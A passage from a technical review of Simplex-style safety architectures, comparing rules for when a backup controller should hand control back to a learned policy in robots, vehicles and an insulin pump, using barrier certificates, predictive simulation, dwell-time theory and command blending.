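A barrier certificate is another way to measure how far a machine is from an unsafe state. It is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state, and the backup never lets it fall from positive to negative. States where h is positive are therefore recoverable.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, used a barrier certificate h to guard a neural network that controls voltage in a microgrid, a small local power network with its own solar panels, batteries and generators. Control returns to the neural network when two conditions hold. The first is h ≥ mη|ḣ|, where η is the length of a control step, ḣ is the current rate of change of h, and m is a number of steps greater than 1. This means h would need at least m steps to reach zero at its current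 rate. The second is that every state variable is far enough inside its operating limits that no command could take it past them within m steps.

The second part is a worst-case test like SOTER's, but the first extrapolates from the rate at which h changes while the backup is driving. For the braking rover, take h to be its distance from the obstacle minus the distance it needs to stop from its current speed. Full braking from the last possible moment keeps the rover exactly at its limit, so h and its rate of change both stay at zero. The first part then becomes 0 ≥ 0 and passes for any m, even though the rover is still heading for the obstacle. Only the second part could keep the policy from regaining control, and whether it did would depend on how the designers had set the operating limits.

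Damare and colleagues call their return rule heuristic, and they accept this because they hold that the rule does not affect safety. They also describe a stricter version that would guarantee at least m steps without a forward switch. It replaces the current rate of change with the largest one possible anywhere within the operating limits. They did not adopt it because it might leave the backup in control for longer than they wanted.

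Mehmood and colleagues use a condition closer to the worst case, for groups of robots in which each robot has its own switch. A robot has one barrier value for its own limits and another for each neighbour. For each value, the switch logic computes λ, the most that the value could fall in one step under any commands the robots involved could send. The backup takes over if any value is below its λ. The policy regains control only when every value is above m times its λ, so one close neighbour is enough to delay the return. In a 50-second simulation of 15 robots flocking together, the backup was in control only 2.47% of the time, but the main controller was a set of hand-written flocking rules, not a network.

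The paper states that after such a return, the forward switch cannot fire for at least m steps. This is true only if λ does not grow during those steps, and it can grow as robots pick up speed. For a pair of flocking robots, the barrier value is √(4a(d − d₀)) − w, where a is the maximum acceleration, d the distance between them, d₀ the minimum allowed distance and w their closing speed. With the simulation's settings (a = 5, d₀ = 2 and steps of 0.1 s), two robots 3.26 units apart and not closing have a barrier value of 5.02 and a λ of 1. If m is 5, both policies regain control. If the robots then accelerate straight at each other, after three steps the barrier value has fallen to 1.02 and λ has risen to 1.75, and the backups take over again. The rover's rule avoids this error because it assumes top speed from the start.

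### Faults that the state does not show

All these rules depend on an accurate state estimate. Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's position estimate is accurate within known bounds, that every obstacle is fixed and on the map, and that there is no wind. If a faulty position sensor caused the takeover, the return check uses the same sensor and may place the machine well inside a set it has already left. The worst-case calculation also depends on the accuracy of its model, as Jäger and colleagues found with a physical robot.

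A second weakness is that a state-only rule has no memory. Suppose the rover's target lies behind an obstacle and the faulty policy drives straight at the target. The backup stops the rover, turns it and drives it away until it has 0.81 m of clearance. The policy then regains control, turns back towards the target and meets the same obstacle. The band makes each round trip last longer, but the cycle can repeat for the rest of the mission, with the rover always safe but never reaching its target. No choice of return set prevents this, because the state in which the policy regains control is itself safe. Preventing it requires information about what the policy would do from that state.

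## Returning control when the policy is predicted to behave safely

The most direct way to find out what the policy would do from the current state is to simulate it before handing over. Phan and colleagues' general return rule does this while the backup is driving. The switch logic computes the command the policy would send now, applies the forward check to it, and uses a model of the machine to work out the next state. It then repeats the process from that state for T more steps. The policy regains control only if the forward check never fires:

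return control in sₜ if FSC(s′ₖ, π(s′ₖ)) is false for k = t, …, t + T

Here FSC is the forward check, π is the policy, and f is the model. The simulated states start at s′ₜ = sₜ and follow s′ₖ₊₁ = f(s′ₖ, π(s′ₖ)). The rule makes T + 1 checks, so if the model is exact, the policy keeps control for at least T + 1 steps.

Phan and colleagues update the network only while the backup controller is in control, so the version they simulate is the one that takes over. Retraining can therefore change the policy's command enough that the system returns control after first refusing to, even if the machine has hardly moved.

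The rule can also break the cycle in which a rover keeps driving back to the same obstacle, but only if the simulation runs far enough ahead. Suppose T is 10 and a faulty policy would accelerate from rest straight at an obstacle 0.81 m away. Its eighth command would trigger the forward switch, so the backup controller keeps control even though the rover's distance rule would allow a return. From 1.09 m or more, all 11 simulated commands pass, and the policy regains control and drives at the obstacle again. The value of T would matter on a rover like this one because the simulation has to cover the drive back to the obstacle, though Phan and colleagues report that their systems were not very sensitive to its exact value.

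### Ten steps ahead with an insulin pump

Phan and colleagues used the simulation rule with T = 10 for their insulin pump, whose backup simply turns the pump off. Their model of the patient has three variables: G, the blood sugar level minus its target of 7.8 mmol/L; I, the insulin in the blood; and x, the insulin still under the skin. With u as the rate at which the pump delivers insulin, and the other letters as positive constants for each patient, the model is:

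- dG/dt = −p₁G − p₂I + p₃
- dI/dt = −kₑI + (kₐ/V)x
- dx/dt = −kₐx + u

Insulin has to pass from the skin into the blood before it lowers blood sugar. A patient can therefore have a normal blood sugar reading while a dangerous amount of insulin has yet to reach the blood, which a return rule based on the reading alone would not detect.

At each simulated step, the policy chooses a dose and the model advances by one time unit (apparently a minute, since the dose is per minute). The forward check then turns the simulated pump off and follows the patient until blood sugar starts to rise. The check passes if blood sugar never fell below 4 mmol/L. The rule simulates the policy for only about ten minutes, but each check is meant to follow the insulin until its effect has peaked. The ten steps affect only how soon the backup controller could take over again.

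However, the forward check can pass an unsafe state when blood sugar is rising but a large recent dose of insulin is still under the skin. The simulation would stop at once, although under the model's equations the level could later peak and fall below 4 mmol/L. Any such error would also affect a return rule that relies on the check. The check should run until the insulin has cleared.

Both the model and the policy also have more information than a real pump would. Phan and colleagues assume that the controller can observe all three variables, and they model only the periods between meals. They note that software can usually reconstruct a hidden state from past readings and commands, but that this is prone to error.

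A prediction-based rule does not guarantee a quick return either. In a simulated pendulum study with the same horizon and a deliberately undertrained policy, the backup took over in 28 of 2,000 runs. It was in control for 4,477 steps in total, an average of 160 steps for each of those 28 runs, and each run lasted at most 500 steps.

### Policy-aware rules against black-box rules

Phan and colleagues call SOTER's return rule more conservative than theirs because it ignores how the policy behaves. This is true if both rules use the same horizon and the same safe set. SOTER's worst-case check includes the policy's own path, so every state that passes it also passes their simulation of the policy. In a passage too narrow for the rover's distance rule, a rule based on simulation would still return control to a policy that steers down the middle.

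The comparison can reverse when the horizons differ. At 0.81 m from the obstacle, the five-step distance rule returns control but the ten-step simulation does not. Withholding control is correct here because this policy would drive straight back toward the obstacle.

Desai and colleagues had anticipated the criticism and objected that such a rule can no longer treat the policy as a black box. This is less of a loss than it sounds if the rule simulates the policy as the machine runs, because it doesn't need to look inside the network and can simulate the new version after an update.

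A prediction made in simulation relies on the policy behaving the same way on the machine. A working copy of the network can pass every simulated step while the real one receives its inputs late, shares a computer with a crashing program or has been altered by an intruder. SOTER's check covers all these cases, provided the commands stay within the known limits.

The prediction rule also depends more on the model. A worst-case check allows for every command, which often, though not always, leaves some room for modelling errors. The simulation follows a single path, and its errors can build up with every step. Phan and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with a model checker when the machine's behaviour is random, but warn that this may take a lot of computation. They leave differences between the model and the real machine to future work.

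Designers could require both a worst-case check over the next period or two and a longer simulation. The check protects against a policy that would act unsafely at once, and the simulation helps avoid returning control shortly before another takeover. The combined rule would return control less often than either rule alone, so it makes most sense where an extra handover is especially undesirable.

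### Policies that drive from camera images

Simulating a policy is harder when its input is a camera image, because the simulator must generate the image the camera would see from each future position. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, where one of their policies was a network that steered a one-tenth-scale car from images.

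Every 50 ms, the software computes the reachable set for the next second, assuming that the policy's proposed command stays fixed. It represents the set as a series of boxes and, if time remains, repeats the computation with smaller time steps to make the boxes tighter. The command counts as safe if no box touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car. After a takeover, the policy regains control once its proposed commands have been safe for 30 control periods, or 1.5 s.

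This is a weaker prediction than Phan and colleagues' simulation because it assumes the current command is held for a second. A steering angle that suits the start of a bend may lead into the wall if held that long, so the check can reject a policy that would have corrected its course. It can also accept a policy whose next command would be unsafe. Requiring 30 safe proposals in a row partly makes up for this. But the backup's top speed is 0.3 m/s and it stops within 0.5 m of an obstacle, so the policy may be tested in easier situations than it would create when in control.

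Musau and colleagues also measured the effect of allowing for model errors in the prediction. The table gives the share of time the camera-based network was in control in simulation, first with the car's exact position and then with a position estimated from its sensors.

| Allowed error in the model's parameters | Network in control, exact position | Network in control, estimated position |
|---|---|---|
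| 0% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| 20% | 63.4% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 45.3% | 41.6% |
| 40% | 36.7% | 17.6% |
| 45% | 37.7% | 1.6% |

The figures combine the effects of the forward switch and the return rule, since both use the same prediction. They show that when designers don't know the machine well, they must choose between a prediction they can't trust and one so cautious that the policy is rarely in control.

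The computation took about 10 ms on average on the car's own computer, out of a budget of 25 ms. Jäger and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2026 that computing reachable sets during operation reduces caution but can strain small devices, so they compute theirs in advance.

### Planning the return

Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) avoid the camera problem in *Dynamic Simplex* by predicting results instead of commands. They ran a learned driving policy and a backup 111,800 times each in a driving simulator, then trained a network to estimate each controller's average speed and likelihood of collision under given conditions, including road type, weather, traffic and sensor faults.

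For the forward switch, the software compares the two controllers' immediate scores, which is fast. For the return, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The search covers the next three stretches of road. It samples changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults, tries different choices of controller along the way, and adds up a score for each step:

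score = speed − likelihood of collision − 0.5 × switching penalty

The speed is on a normalised scale. The penalty starts with the second switch and grows with each later one. The policy regains control if the search favours it, but never at intersections, on roundabouts or during lane changes. Before taking over, it runs in shadow mode to catch up with the car's current state.

With 500 simulated futures per decision, the search took 0.94 s on average on a powerful desktop computer. Luo and colleagues argue that a return can wait this long because the backup is driving while the search runs. With 2,000 futures, a decision took 3 s and the average number of switches fell from 5.4 to 3.3, but the average journey lengthened from 197 s to 231 s.

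The experiments compare this planner with a rule that uses the immediate score both to switch to the backup controller and to switch back. Each drove 30 times around each of four tracks. Without sensor faults, the planner returned control less often on every track, for example 2.4 times instead of 4.5 on the first. When the centre camera became permanently blocked at a random moment, the immediate rule failed to finish 33 of 120 runs and the planner failed to finish 6. Looking ahead helps most here because the camera stays blocked on the next stretch of road.

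The method's main weakness as a safety rule is that its score gives speed and collision likelihood equal weight. A gain of 0.1 in normalised speed can therefore offset a 10-percentage-point rise in the likelihood of a collision. Neither SOTER nor Phan and colleagues' design lets speed offset collision risk. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not verifiable and expect real systems to add verified conditions for the forward switch. Their backup was also poor, failing to finish any of its 30 runs on one track, which made returning control more attractive than it would be with a reliable backup.

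### When the inputs look familiar again

A policy is more likely to fail on inputs unlike its training data, so another possible sign that it can resume control is that its inputs resemble that data again. Luo and colleagues' system monitors this with a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images and rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. The monitor converts the errors into a running measure of evidence that the images are unfamiliar. It raises an alarm when that measure passes 100, so a single unfamiliar image won't necessarily trigger it.

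When the alarm starts or stops, the planner chooses again which controller should drive, so familiar inputs don't automatically return control to the learned policy. The planner also estimates how long alarms usually last, and its fault models distinguish temporary faults, such as sun glare on a camera, from permanent ones, such as a broken lens.

This caution is justified because a policy can handle an input badly even when it has trained on similar ones. Before retraining, Phan and colleagues' rover policy sent unrecoverable commands in a tenth of its test runs on the course where it had trained, and a familiarity monitor would probably not have flagged most of those runs.

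*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned balancing policy as the backup for a walking humanoid robot. A monitor estimates whether the balancing policy could bring the robot to a stable standing position within 3 s, and it treats states where its estimate is very uncertain as unrecoverable. The balancing policy takes over when either the estimated risk or the uncertainty passes a threshold, and it keeps control until the robot is stationary. The monitor makes no prediction about the walking policy, so engineers can use it with any task policy, but it can't prevent the robot from repeating the movement that made it stumble.

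### Legged robots with a learned recovery policy

In 2024, a four-legged robot returned control using a learned prediction of its own policy. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, paired a fast running policy, which reached 3.1 m/s, with a slower recovery policy. A third network estimates a value V for the running policy:

V(s) = max{ζ(s), min{l(s), V(f(s, π(s)))}}

The function ζ is positive when the robot has collided with something, and l is zero or negative when the robot has reached its goal. V is then zero or negative exactly when the running policy would reach the goal from state s without a collision. This resembles Phan and colleagues' simulation with a horizon that extends to the goal, except that the network is trained in advance to estimate V and can do so in one calculation. He and colleagues train the network on a slightly modified version of the formula. They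 avoid simulating images because V depends on the distances to obstacles in 11 directions, which another network estimates from the camera.

The running policy is in control when V is below a threshold slightly under zero, and the recovery policy is in control otherwise. Switching in both directions uses the same threshold, with no hysteresis band, so small changes in V near the threshold could cause chattering. The recovery policy also follows speed and turning commands that the software selects using V. If the network overestimates safety in some situation, the same error can delay the takeover, misdirect the recovery and cause control to return too early.

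This design does not treat the policy as a black box. Its value network describes one particular running policy, so engineers have to retrain the network when they change that policy.

Several newer systems for legged robots check only whether the body has recovered. *REBot* (2025) trains a recovery policy to bring a four-legged robot back to its normal height and tilt, with slow-moving joints, after it dodges an obstacle. After a four-legged robot has been braced against a wall, *ELEVATE* (2026) returns it to its usual controller once its tilt is at most 0.20 radians (about 11°) and every joint has been moving slowly for 0.3 s. In simulation, *METATRON* (2026) interrupts a humanoid's task when its torso drops below 65% of its upright height and resumes the task above 90%. These rules take little computation and have clear margins, but none of them tests what the robot will do next. *Physical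 AI* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that a robot that has reached a safe state may still be unable to complete the rest of its task.

*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) uses prediction to decide when to switch away from the policy performing an acrobatic move, but not when to return to it. During the move, the system estimates whether the robot can still finish and, if not, whether it can abort and stay upright. If it can do neither, the system switches to a policy that limits the damage of a fall. The system cannot reverse any of these switches until the move is over. This suits a somersault, which leaves little time to resume after an abort.

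Another option is to train one policy that can both work and recover. *ReLoco* (2026) does this on a full-size humanoid, which walks, runs and gets up with the same network. In 47 trials with external kicks, the robot stayed standing in 5 and its hardware protection stopped it in 8. In the other 34, it fell, kept running the policy and got up by itself. This design needs no rule for returning control, but it also has no separate recovery controller to take over if the network causes the failure.

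## Returning control only after a minimum time

After a takeover, the backup keeps control for at least a fixed dwell time, even if the state looks safe sooner. This rule requires only a clock, whereas a prediction rule requires a model of the machine and a copy of the policy.

The rule comes from the study of switched systems, in which several controllers take turns running the same machine. Switching can cause trouble even if every controller works well alone, and control theorists have formulas for how long each turn must last. It is less clear that those formulas apply to a learned policy.

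### Why two stable controllers can be unstable together

A controller is stable if, left in charge, it always brings the machine back to its target. *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) starts from the known fact that a machine switching among stable controllers can still drift arbitrarily far from its target.

Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, use an example small enough to follow by hand. The state consists of two numbers, x and y, which are both zero at the target. Under the first controller, the next state is:

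- x′ = 1.05x + 0.5y
- y′ = −3.20x − 1.53y

Under the second controller, the equation for x is the same, but y′ = −0.69x + 0.22y. The table applies these equations to a machine that starts at x = 1, y = 0 and shows its distance from the target, √(x² + y²), after each step.

| Step | First controller alone | Second controller alone | Alternating every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
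| 1 | 3.37 | 1.26 | 3.37 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.97 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 4.70 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.11 |

The first controller corrects x by making y large, and then needs a few steps to bring y back down. After step 2, x has overshot to −0.50 whichever controller made that step. If the first controller made it, y is +1.54, which pushes x back towards zero, but if the second made it, y is −1.43, which pushes x further away, and the first controller then makes an even larger correction. The peaks grow by about 18% every two steps.

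Slower switching cures this. If each controller drives for two steps at a time, the deviation shrinks by about 41% every four steps.

### How long each turn must last

Each stable controller has its own Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the controller settles the machine. Suppose that under either controller this value falls at least as fast as e^(−λt), where λ is the decay rate. The machine's state doesn't change at the instant of a switch, but the analysis must then use the other controller's function, which may have a higher value at the same state. For example, if the two functions are x² + 4y² and 4x² + y², switching from the first to the second at x = 1, y = 0 raises the value from 1 to 4.

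Let μ be the largest factor by which a switch can raise the value. A turn of length τ followed by a switch then multiplies the value by at most μe^(−λτ). The machine settles if this product is below 1, which requires

τ > ln μ / λ

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, each turn must last more than 2.8 s. The value could grow by 47% from one switch to the next with turns of 2 s, but it falls by at least 46% with turns of 4 s.

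The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes the worst possible jump at every switch, so a machine may well tolerate faster switching than the formula allows.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* proves a formula of this type and extends it to controllers that adapt or respond late. Adaptation and delay both reduce the decay rate. In the paper's example, μ is 2.2 and λ is 0.609 per second, so the wait is 1.3 s without adaptation or delay. A delay of d seconds lowers the decay rate by 2.5d, which lengthens the wait as follows.

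| Total delay in sensing and computing | Required wait |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.3 s |
| 0.05 s | 1.6 s |
| 0.10 s | 2.2 s |
| 0.20 s | 7.2 s |
| 0.25 s | No wait satisfies the condition |

Delay could therefore matter a good deal for a large network that computes each command slowly. The paper's simulations only roughly confirm the formula. The paper reports the stability boundary without delay as about 1.2 s in the text and 1.35 s in a figure caption. The second value is slightly above the 1.3 s that should have been enough, which is possible because the researchers estimated the constants.

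### Counting in control steps

Nakamura and colleagues use a version that suits digital controllers and needs only one measure of distance. They describe each controller by two numbers. Without disturbances, the distance from the target after t steps is at most κρᵗ times the starting distance. Here κ allows for an initial overshoot like the one in the table, and ρ, which is below 1, is the rate of decay per step. A turn of τ steps is long enough if κρ^τ < 1, so that

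τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

For κ = 5 and ρ = 0.9, the result is 15.3, so each controller must stay active for at least 16 steps. At the rover's time step of 0.1 s, that would be 1.6 s.

Their algorithm chooses among four candidate controllers by comparing the cost each would have incurred so far, and a filter holds each choice for a minimum time. For these candidates κ is 5.2 and ρ is 0.78, which gives a minimum of 7 steps. The researchers ran 300 trials with costs designed to encourage frequent switching between the two controllers in the table. Without the filter, the machine strayed much further from its target and its costs were significantly higher. In another experiment, where the costs were not designed to encourage switching, the algorithm performed about as well without the filter. Fast switching is dangerous only in certain patterns, and a minimum time guards against those patterns without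 anyone having to identify them.

The formula guarantees that the state stays bounded, but the bound can be very loose. Suppose the machine starts at its target and each disturbance is at most 0.2, as in the experiments. Under a single controller, the formulas guarantee that the distance from the target never exceeds 4.7. With switching and a wait of 7 steps, the guaranteed limit is 289. It falls to 48 for a wait of 10 steps and 34 for 14 steps. The real machine would probably stay well within these limits. But a designer who needs a guarantee that a robot stays within 1 m of its path should not choose the shortest wait that satisfies the inequality.

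### Allowing some quick switches

A fixed dwell time rules out every quick switch, including harmless ones. Hespanha and Morse relax it to an average. Their condition limits the number of switches N in any interval of length T:

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ_D

Here τ_D is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, is the number of switches allowed in a burst. If N₀ is 3 and τ_D is 10 s, the system may switch three times in quick succession but no more than six times in any 30 s.

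The derivation extends the one for a fixed wait. Over T seconds with N switches, the Lyapunov value changes by a factor of at most μ^N e^(−λT). Substituting the limit on N gives

μ^(N₀) × e^(−(λ − ln μ/τ_D)T)

The second factor shrinks over time if τ_D > ln μ / λ, the same threshold as before. The first factor comes from allowing a burst of switches. With μ = 4 and N₀ = 3, it is 64. Because the functions grow with the square of the distance, the bound on the deviation becomes about eight times as large. The machine would still settle eventually, but it could leave the recoverable region before then.

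Hespanha and Morse proved that, for any N₀, a long enough average dwell time exists for any suitable family of stable linear controllers and for some nonlinear ones. The designer still has to choose N₀ in advance. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) shows that a single guarantee can cover every N₀ only if the machine is stable under any switching.

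A wait that is long enough as a fixed dwell time may be too short as an average dwell time. The value ln μ / λ works for both. Designers can calculate shorter waits from the machine's actual motion during each controller's turn, but these are safe only as fixed dwell times.

An average dwell time is easy to enforce with credits. The system starts with N₀ credits, uses one at each switch and gains one every τ_D seconds. In a Simplex system, the switch to the backup can never wait for a credit, because the backup must always be able to take over. The return rule should therefore require two credits, one for the return and one for the takeover that may follow.

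### Finding a wait without knowing the machine

All these formulas need constants that engineers normally calculate from a model. In *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026) estimate the dwell times from data while the machine runs. Their motivating example is a doctor who switches a patient between treatments without knowing exactly how the patient responds to each, and may do harm by switching too soon.

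The method covers linear systems with random noise. At each switch, the algorithm learns which mode comes next and decides how to control the current mode and when to leave it. It must keep the expected squared distance from the target at the next switch below a fixed fraction of its current value, plus an allowance for noise. The extra loss from not knowing the machine grows roughly as the number of switches to the power 3/4, so 16 times as many switches produce about 8 times as much extra loss. Each "malignant" switch, meaning one that tends to increase the loss from later switches, adds further loss.

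The method would be useful for a backup controller on a machine that changes, such as a delivery robot with a new load. But it limits the average distance, not the worst case. It also assumes that the algorithm decides when every switch happens, whereas a forward switch can't be postponed until the estimate is good enough.

### A hysteresis band already imposes a wait

If the forward and return thresholds are h apart, and the quantity they measure changes by at most L per second, moving from one threshold to the other takes at least h/L seconds. The rover's 0.40 m band therefore guarantees half a second at 0.8 m/s. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* shows that a separate clock is unnecessary if the guaranteed time exceeds the dwell-time threshold. However, the required band can be impractically wide. If the rover's two controllers had μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the band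 would have to be 2.2 m wide, and the policy would regain control only 2.6 m from the nearest obstacle. In a field with 12 obstacles, the rover might rarely be that far from all of them.

Hespanha and Morse found a similar link for an average dwell time. In their system, each of m candidate controllers has a score that sums its past prediction errors, discounted at a rate of 2λ. The system switches controllers only when the current controller's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest score. This guarantees an average dwell time of ln(1 + h)/(2λm). With two controllers, h = 1 and λ = 0.1 per second, the guaranteed average is 1.7 s.

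Waiting a minimum time does not guarantee that the state has crossed a band, although crossing a band always takes some time. A rover that brakes fully from top speed stops after 0.5 s, exactly at the limit of the recoverable region. A rule that returned control after 0.5 s without checking the state would leave the learned policy no margin. The minimum time must be long enough for the backup to restore some margin, or the rule must also check the state.

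The band's guarantee depends on the measured quantity changing smoothly. In one of Jäger and colleagues' 2026 tests on a physical robot, the navigation software replanned the path, the path's estimated curvature jumped, and the backup took over for a single control period. A jump in a position estimate could also cross a whole band in one step. A dwell time still holds in such cases because it depends only on elapsed time.

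### How a delivery robot got a wait of 12.45 s

Jäger and colleagues (2025) based the dwell time on simulations of the backup alone. They combined 21 starting distances from the path, 63 headings and 9 positions between waypoints into 11,907 starting states. From each state they simulated the backup for 15 s on 100 random paths, a total of 1,190,700 runs. A run counted as settled if the robot stayed within 0.1 m of the path for at least 1.5 s.

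Some runs never settled because the backup steers towards a point a fixed 1 m ahead, which made the robot weave from side to side on some curves. The researchers therefore shrank the recoverable region until it contained no starting state from which the robot had failed to settle. From the remaining states, the robot strayed at most 0.681 m from the path. The researchers reduced this limit by 0.05 m, the farthest the robot can move in one control period. The longest settling time from any state in the resulting region, 12.45 s, became the dwell time. The policy regains control only when this time has passed and the robot is inside the region.

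This quantity shows how long the backup needs to settle the robot in the worst simulated case. Unlike ln μ / λ, it involves neither the learned policy nor the jump at a switch.

Every takeover, however mild, must also last the worst-case time. At the backup's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m during the wait, most of one side of the square test track, which helps explain why the policy added so little speed there. The 2026 design uses no timer and ends a takeover when the robot enters the certified ellipse around the path. In simulations that matched its safety proof, takeovers averaged 2.3 to 2.8 s, depending on the backup, and never exceeded 4.45 s. The two studies used different speed limits and recovery tests, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much of the 12.45 s was unnecessary.

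However, the figure may be too short for some situations. When the researchers deliberately ran a poorly trained policy on the square track, the robot strayed 0.936 m under Simplex, well beyond the 0.681 m from the simulations. They attribute this to sharp corners that the random paths had not included. If so, the corners could also make the robot take longer to settle. The simulations also ended after 15 s and counted slower runs as failures, so the method could not have produced a longer wait.

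The researchers suggest using an average dwell time to return control sooner, and note that it would need stricter monitoring. They would also have to derive that average separately. The 12.45 s came from simulated motion, so by Della Rossa and Tanwani's result it can't simply be reused as an average.

### What a wait proves about an unproved policy

The dwell-time theorems above assume that every controller is stable. Nakamura and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and they can select stable candidates in advance because they know how their machine behaves. In a Simplex system, nobody has shown that the learned policy is stable, which is why the system has a backup controller.

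Zhai and colleagues (2001), in *Stability analysis of switched systems with stable and unstable subsystems*, extended the average dwell-time approach to systems that include unstable parts. A simple calculation shows what changes. Suppose the Lyapunov value can grow at a rate g while the policy drives. In each cycle, the policy drives for p seconds, the backup drives for b seconds, and there are two switches. The machine is sure to settle only if

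λb > gp + 2 ln μ

With λ = 0.5, g = 0.2 and μ = 4, the backup needs about 9.5 s to make up for 10 s of policy control and about 30 s to make up for 60 s. No fixed wait is long enough unless each period of policy control also has a maximum length. Engineers usually don't know g for a neural network policy, so they can't calculate the wait.

A minimum wait therefore guarantees much less in a Simplex system than in the theory it comes from. If the analysis of the backup is right, the wait gives the backup enough time to settle the machine, but it guarantees nothing after control returns to the policy. From then on, the forward switch has to contain whatever the policy does. If the switch works, the machine's state can't grow without bound as it does in the alternating example, but the system can still switch repeatedly inside the recoverable region.

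### Why the policy should not have a minimum time

In the theory, a dwell time, or minimum time in control, applies to every controller. *SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) follows this in a Simplex design for self-driving vehicles, imposing a minimum time on the high-performance controller as well as the backup to rule out infinitely many switches in a finite time. Taken literally, this would stop the backup from taking over until the policy's minimum time had passed.

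A minimum time for the policy is either redundant or dangerous. For example, the rover's policy regains control 0.81 m from the nearest obstacle. If it had to keep control for at least 1 s, it could drive 0.8 m towards the obstacle at top speed before the backup was allowed to act, leaving 0.01 m in which to stop. A minimum of 0.5 s would be safe, but only because the band already ensures that the forward switch can't trigger during that time.

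Hespanha and Morse warned of the same problem in 1999. In a nonlinear system, keeping a bad controller in place for a fixed time can lead to "finite escape", in which the state becomes infinite before the time is up. For example, a quantity x that grows at a rate of x² per second goes from 1 to infinity in one second. A digital switch that decides once per control step rules out infinitely fast switching without this risk.

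The backup can run for a minimum time because, by definition, it keeps the machine safe for as long as it is in control. A long wait harms only the machine's performance.

### Whether a shared Lyapunov function removes the need to wait

If one Lyapunov function decreases under every controller, switching never raises its value, so μ = 1, ln μ = 0 and the required wait is zero. Della Rossa and Tanwani note that a system is stable under any switching exactly when it has such a shared function. *Stability of switched systems*, by Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, gives a condition on linear controllers that guarantees a shared function. In the simplest case, the controllers have the same combined effect in whichever order they act. The two controllers in the table can't share a Lyapunov function, because alternating between them is unstable.

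Jäger and colleagues (2026) used this theory to argue against a compulsory wait. They wrote that the function behind their certified ellipse acts as a common Lyapunov function, and that the system is therefore stable under arbitrary switching once the robot is inside the ellipse.

Their proof doesn't support this for the switch to the policy. It shows that the function falls for every path curvature the robot might meet while the backup drives, so the curvature can change any number of times during a recovery. The researchers prove nothing about the function while the policy drives. If it also fell then, the robot would never leave the ellipse after a return, and the backup would never have to intervene again. In their experiments the backup did have to intervene again, both when they injected faults and, occasionally, when an imitation-trained policy drove on a city course.

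Dropping the minimum time may still be reasonable because the ellipse test directly measures what the wait was meant to show, that the backup has settled the robot. A robot that recovers in one second then doesn't have to wait another eleven. Without the minimum time, the gap between the ellipse and the larger region used by the forward switch protects against chattering by acting as a hysteresis band.

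That band may guarantee the policy only a short time in control. In the model-based simulations, some takeovers began with the robot a millimetre or less from the path, so its heading must have triggered them. The robot can turn at up to 6.5 rad/s, fast enough to face the opposite direction in about half a second. A faulty policy could therefore trigger another takeover within half a second of regaining control.

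### Waiting for a fault to pass

Waiting also gives a temporary fault time to end, which no test of the robot's position can do. In the model-based simulations, the injected fault reversed the policy's steering for 3 s, while the shortest takeovers lasted between 0.45 s and 0.8 s. If one of these takeovers began early in the fault, the policy would have regained control with its steering still reversed.

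Something similar may have happened on the physical robot. On the gentlest curve, with a ten-step forward check, the three choices of backup produced 25, 27 and 28 takeovers, although the researchers injected at most 10 faults in each series. The corresponding series with a 15-step check had only 6 to 10 takeovers, so repeated returns into the same fault can explain at most part of the extra takeovers. The researchers don't say what caused them.

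The useful length of the wait depends on how long faults last, not on how fast the backup settles the robot. Suppose faults last 3 s on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. A fault present at the takeover would still be there about 43% of the time after 2.5 s, 14% after 6 s, and 1.6% after 12.45 s. Designers could combine the ellipse test with a minimum wait chosen from records of past faults, though no wait helps with a permanent fault.

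## Avoiding the handover by blending or correcting commands

Under all the rules so far, the policy gets control back at a single moment. Some engineers argue that the trouble comes from handing over all at once, and that shifting control gradually avoids the need to choose that moment. A sudden change can also be harmful in itself. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) give the example of a pacemaker with two controllers, where a jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute can make the patient dizzy.

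Blending and command correction both avoid the jump. Engineers call software that corrects commands a safety filter.

### A small car with weighted steering

If w is the backup's weight, a blend sends the command

(1 − w) × policy's command + w × backup's command

The original Simplex architecture allows the weight w to be only 0 or 1. Ramakrishna and colleagues also allowed values in between, in steps of 0.05, and tested this on a one-tenth-scale car. The policy was a network that steered from camera images. The second controller found the lane markings by conventional image processing and steered straight ahead or 30° to either side. A reinforcement learning program adjusted the weight and the speed, with a reward that increased with speed and decreased when the camera lost sight of a lane marking.

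The program settled on a weight of w = 0.05 on straights, 0.15 near curves and 0.20 in them. In ten laps at 0.65 m/s, the network alone left the track 8 times in the curves, the image-processing controller alone 10 times and the blend 3 times. The blend averaged about 0.4 m/s, compared with 0.29 to 0.39 m/s for either controller alone. Running both controllers and choosing the weight lengthened each control cycle from about 80 ms to 130 ms.

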